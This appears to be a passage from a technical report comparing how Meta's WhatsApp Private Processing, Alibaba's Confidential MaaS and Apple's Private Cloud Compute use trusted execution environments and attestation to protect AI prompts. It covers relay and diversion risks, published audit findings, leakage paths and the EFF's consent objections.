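| Meta's gateway | That some genuine WhatsApp user sent a request, and its size and time |
| The host of the virtual machine | Encrypted data, and its size and time |
| Orchestrator and predictors, including their GPUs | The prompt and the answer |

The relay is meant to hide whose prompts the gateway is handling, so that a Meta insider who has compromised one machine can't steer a particular person's prompts to it. Random routing protects a user less over many sessions. If one machine in 500 is compromised and a user opens 100 sessions, the chance that at least one reaches that machine is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18 percent. For some features, the phone uses the relay only while Meta selects a machine, then connects over Meta's own network, which may reveal the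 phone's address. For those features, Meta relies on random selection, a minimum number of machines to choose from, and strict limits on retries.

#### The binding value

In their table of seven binding values, Sardar and colleagues moved Meta from the TLS nonce alone to an attestation nonce plus the server's public key. The October white paper, which came out later, gives the contents in more detail:

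```
bundle      = nonce from the ClientHello, AMD's certificates, proofs from the software log
report data = H(public key), H(bundle)
```

The October version includes nothing from the key exchange, so, like the other designs that use a nonce and a public key, it should fail in the formal model, where the private key can leak.

The leak would be hard to arrange because the virtual machine makes a new key pair for each connection, as Cocos AI's server does. The connection's secrets are in memory at almost the same time as the private key, and an attacker who can copy those doesn't need a relay. The key also signs only its own certificate and one handshake, so an attacker using a side channel that leaks a little with each signature would have very few signatures to exploit. A bug that exposed the authentication key but not the session's secrets would still allow a relay, which a binding value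 derived from the handshake would prevent.

Meta's list of threats includes an attacker who steals such a key to redirect clients to a computer without a TEE. Meta counters this with the nonce, but a relay attacker can forward the nonce, so the protection against a relay comes from the key's short lifetime.

#### What the reviewers found

*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes 28 problems from the company's audit of the system before launch, eight of them of high severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and gave reasons for not fixing the other eight, which were all of low or informational severity.

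One high-impact flaw resembles the settings-file problem in the diversion example. Meta's virtual machine loaded environment variables (settings that programs read as they start) after the platform had measured it. A malicious insider could have used one to make the system load extra code, which might have sent every prompt to another server while the evidence stayed valid. Meta now restricts the characters in these variables and rejects dangerous variables. A second flaw let the host describe fake hardware devices to the virtual machine and give them access to its memory, also without changing the measurement. A third let firmware with known holes report a newer patch level than it had, because the app didn't check the claim. The app now checks the patch level in AMD's signed certificate.

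The evidence also lacked any value from the client. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its evidence and TLS keys and impersonated Meta's service indefinitely. This account suggests that the report data already covered the public key, because otherwise the attacker wouldn't have needed the TLS keys. If so, Sardar's two table rows overstate how much Meta's binding changed. Meta fixed the flaw by adding the client's TLS random number to the evidence. Trail of Bits recommends going further by attesting a value derived from the handshake transcript, and names the post-handshake draft by Sardar, Fossati and colleagues as an example.

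The reviewers used no formal methods and didn't describe a relay, but their recommendation shows that they understood where the design was weak. Most of their serious findings concerned unmeasured inputs and missing checks, problems that a protocol model would have assumed didn't exist. A second company, NCC Group (2025), spent 115 person-days on a separate review whose scope included the attested connection.

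The disclosure timeline by Sardar and colleagues shows no public response from Meta to the relay finding. The September version records acknowledgements and advisories from other vendors but doesn't mention Meta. In the October white paper, the phone still verifies a nonce and a public key.

Meta has done more to address diversion. The contents list of Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) includes a finding that the evidence was "not bound to Meta-specific machines", so any genuine AMD machine with the right measurement might have passed. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised hosts in an external log. Combined with a check in the app, the log works like a signed list of permitted chips. In its description of the app's checks, Meta says the app requires all the expected log entries, but doesn't say explicitly that a chip's entry is among them.

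#### Who checks, and against what

The WhatsApp app contains AMD's root key, minimum firmware versions, the rules for an acceptable configuration and the public key of Cloudflare, which keeps the log of approved software. Before it sends a prompt, the app verifies AMD's signature, the nonce, the hash of the server's public key and Cloudflare's signature on each piece of software. It refuses software that has expired or that Meta has revoked.

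Meta writes the app, however, so users depend on Meta to check its own servers, just as they already depend on its app to encrypt their messages. A user can turn on reports, which are off by default, and export the evidence, certificates and Cloudflare signatures from past requests. A researcher can verify these with other software, although Meta's app recorded them.

Users have to trust Cloudflare not to alter the log, which Meta calls "a simple log maintained by a third party". Many transparency logs instead use a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets outsiders detect a deleted or altered entry. Meta releases the programs to eligible researchers but keeps the models and the system prompts (standing instructions to the model) private, so outsiders can check only whether the models and prompts have changed. Trail of Bits also found that others couldn't reproduce the virtual machine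 image from its source, so researchers have to inspect the finished program rather than rebuild it and compare hashes. In *WhatsApp Private Processing*, a page for security researchers, Meta says it expects to publish the policy definitions and reference code for attestation.

#### After the prompt has arrived

Meta describes several ways in which data can leave the protected machine once a program there has decrypted the prompt.

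Engineers can't log in to the virtual machines, so the machines export selected logs. A filter lets out only messages that match an approved list, and the measurement covers the filter. Before a virtual machine has generated its TLS key, it may export logs without restriction, which is reasonable because no user has connected yet. The application's own code filters structured logs, such as error reports. If a developer overlooks a fragment of a prompt in an error message, the attestation evidence won't reveal the leak.

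**Traffic patterns.** Encryption doesn't hide how much data a machine sends or when. Trail of Bits found that Meta didn't mask the size of the model's output. An observer can tell a long answer from a short one, and if a service sends an answer word by word, the sizes of the pieces can reveal more. Meta says it hides the size of traffic to models that classify a user's input, since an observer might otherwise infer the classification.

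When the model needs current information, it writes a search query and sends it in plain text to Meta's infrastructure, which passes it to a search company. Meta allows up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, and doesn't link them to the user's identity, but 500 characters are enough to include a name and a diagnosis. Users can see the queries and turn searches off, but they can't read the private system prompt that helps determine what goes into a query.

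**Physical access.** Meta quotes a general definition of a TEE that includes protection from people with physical access to the hardware, but cautions that actual guarantees vary. Trail of Bits says more directly that SEV-SNP doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks. Meta's defences are encrypted memory, routing that hides whose prompts a machine is processing, and data centre guards, whom Meta employs and users can't verify.

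In 2026 Meta extended Private Processing from individual features to whole conversations with its assistant, under the name Incognito Chat. Before then, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), Meta's systems could read these conversations. The change makes each session more valuable to an attacker. The servers keep no history, so the phone resends the earlier conversation with every request, and someone who intercepts only the last request gets the whole conversation.

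*Meta AI's Incognito Chat* quotes Mark Zuckerberg comparing the result to end-to-end encryption. The commentary is favourable but calls the system's verifiable transparency partial. Meta's white paper says more carefully that the system aims for the same level of privacy with a different technology that needs different guarantees. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation hold the keys, but here Meta's computers also hold them, and the user relies on AMD, NVIDIA and the software to keep the keys from Meta.

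### Alibaba's Confidential MaaS

Alibaba Cloud sells access to AI models in confidential virtual machines as Confidential Model as a Service (CMaaS). Gu and colleagues analysed its published client software and classify the service as a gateway design with an inner payload. The customer's HTTPS connection ends at Alibaba's gateway. Attestation evidence endorses the inference node's public key, which the client uses to set up new secrets for each exchange. The client then encrypts the prompt with those secrets.

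The attestation check runs either in Alibaba's software development kit, which a customer builds into its own program, or in a proxy, which requires no changes to the program. A hospital that runs the proxy on its own computers decides for itself what evidence to accept. If another party ran the proxy, it could read the prompts before they were encrypted.

In the endpoint-substitution model, a thief who steals the credential for Alibaba's gateway gains less than a thief with Halden's TLS key did in the relay example. The thief can impersonate the gateway, but a separate key protects the prompt. To read the prompt, the thief also needs the node's private key, or a protected machine that the client accepts and the thief can read. Gu and colleagues classify the node's key as one that Alibaba renews periodically, so a stolen copy stays useful until the next renewal.

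CMaaS is weaker at telling machines apart. In Gu and colleagues' classification, the client accepts an environment because the hardware maker vouches for it, without separate approval from Alibaba. Requests could therefore be diverted to another accepted machine, although an outsider would still need the gateway's credential and a way to get the prompt out. Alibaba already has the credential and controls the route, so the hospital relies on the measured software and the hardware's resistance to physical attack for protection against Alibaba's own staff. The gateway also has access to the customer's identity and the timing and approximate length of its requests.

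The extra encryption slows down large transfers. CMaaS encrypts the payload and then converts it to Base64, a text format that turns every three bytes into four, so a 64-megabyte scan grows to about 85 megabytes. In Gu and colleagues' tests, CMaaS took between 1.8 and 5.7 times as long as their own competing design, TLSLatch, for a transfer of that size. The exact ratios may not carry over to Alibaba's service, because they had a competing design and adapted CMaaS to run on their Hygon test machine. The difference would hardly matter for the doctor's few pages of text.

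### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to process AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. PCC runs on servers with Apple's own chips, rather than in confidential virtual machines, and these servers check and measure their software as they start. Gu and colleagues explain that the user's device encrypts the secrets for a request to the public keys of attested nodes. A node recovers the secrets with its private key, which changes periodically. A PCC session is therefore a request encrypted to a node's key, much as in CMaaS, and what matters is whether the private key exists only in that node.

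PCC accepts only machines that Apple has authorised, whereas CMaaS relies on the hardware maker to vouch for them. Someone who buys a Mac can't present it to an iPhone as a PCC server, provided Apple's authorisation process is sound. This solves most of the diversion problem, but it also means that Apple makes the chip, runs the data centre, and writes both the server's software and the software on the device that checks the server. With Halden, AMD or Intel could contradict a dishonest operator, but no outside company vouches for the evidence from an Apple server.

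Apple's substitute is software transparency, which lets outsiders examine what runs on the servers. A researcher can look for code that mishandles prompts or writes them to logs, but can't use software transparency to find out whether someone in the data centre has opened a server or whether Apple has authorised a machine that it shouldn't have. Gu and colleagues likewise conclude that the security of such services still depends on how the provider authorises deployments and controls its infrastructure.

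| | Private Processing | CMaaS | Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key that the evidence endorses | A new TLS key for each connection | A node's key | A node's request-decryption key |
| Who vouches for the hardware | AMD; the virtual machine checks NVIDIA's GPU | The maker of the processor | Apple |
| Who approves individual machines | Meta, in a public log | Nobody beyond the maker | Apple |
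| Who performs the client's check | The WhatsApp app | Alibaba's kit or a proxy | The user's Apple device |
| What stays unproven | Physical access, private system prompts, handling of prompts by approved code | Physical access, handling of prompts by approved code, what the gateway records | Physical access, Apple's own authorisations |

### Google and OpenAI

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute. According to *Google says new cloud-based “Private AI Compute” is just as secure*, it runs on Google's own AI chips with a TEE that uses AMD technology, and devices connect directly to the protected space over an encrypted link. The title's comparison with local processing goes too far, because a phone that processes a prompt itself has no remote machine to identify and no session to bind. The article also does not specify what the report data contain, which would determine whether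 a relay is possible.

OpenAI has described similar plans. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes the company's aim of keeping conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI, and interprets this as a service that processes data in a TEE. A client cannot verify a service from a stated aim alone. Before sending sensitive prompts to either service, the hospital would need to know which key the evidence endorses, how long that key lasts and who can add a machine to the accepted set.

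### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation, raises the prior question of whether the data should leave the phone at all. It argues that companies are adding AI features without clear guidance on how users can control what those features access. It says app makers must not weaken the security of encrypted conversations by letting AI features leak messages automatically. It also demands an accessible way to switch AI access off, and says AI built into a device's operating system should never reach encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in.

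Session binding can't satisfy these demands. Even a perfect proof of where a message arrived doesn't mean the phone's owner agreed to send it. One person's agreement also doesn't cover everyone in a group conversation, because the other members have the messages too and may ask for a summary.

Meta responds that Private Processing is optional, that nothing goes there without a user's action, and that the app shows when a feature uses it. A WhatsApp setting called Advanced Chat Privacy lets people block the use of AI features on messages in a chat. EFF's *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does* (2025) found the setting useful but limited, because by default anyone in the chat can turn it off. A group's administrator can prevent this by restricting who can edit the group's settings.

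EFF's concern about Apple involves a path outside PCC, which EFF mentions only as something that Apple Intelligence can use. Citing other researchers, EFF reports that when someone dictates a WhatsApp message to Siri, the text goes to Apple as well as to WhatsApp. Apple replied that this is expected for apps that use its Siri interface, and says it doesn't keep the transcript unless the user has agreed to help improve Siri and dictation. A user who knows about PCC might reasonably assume that all such requests go there.
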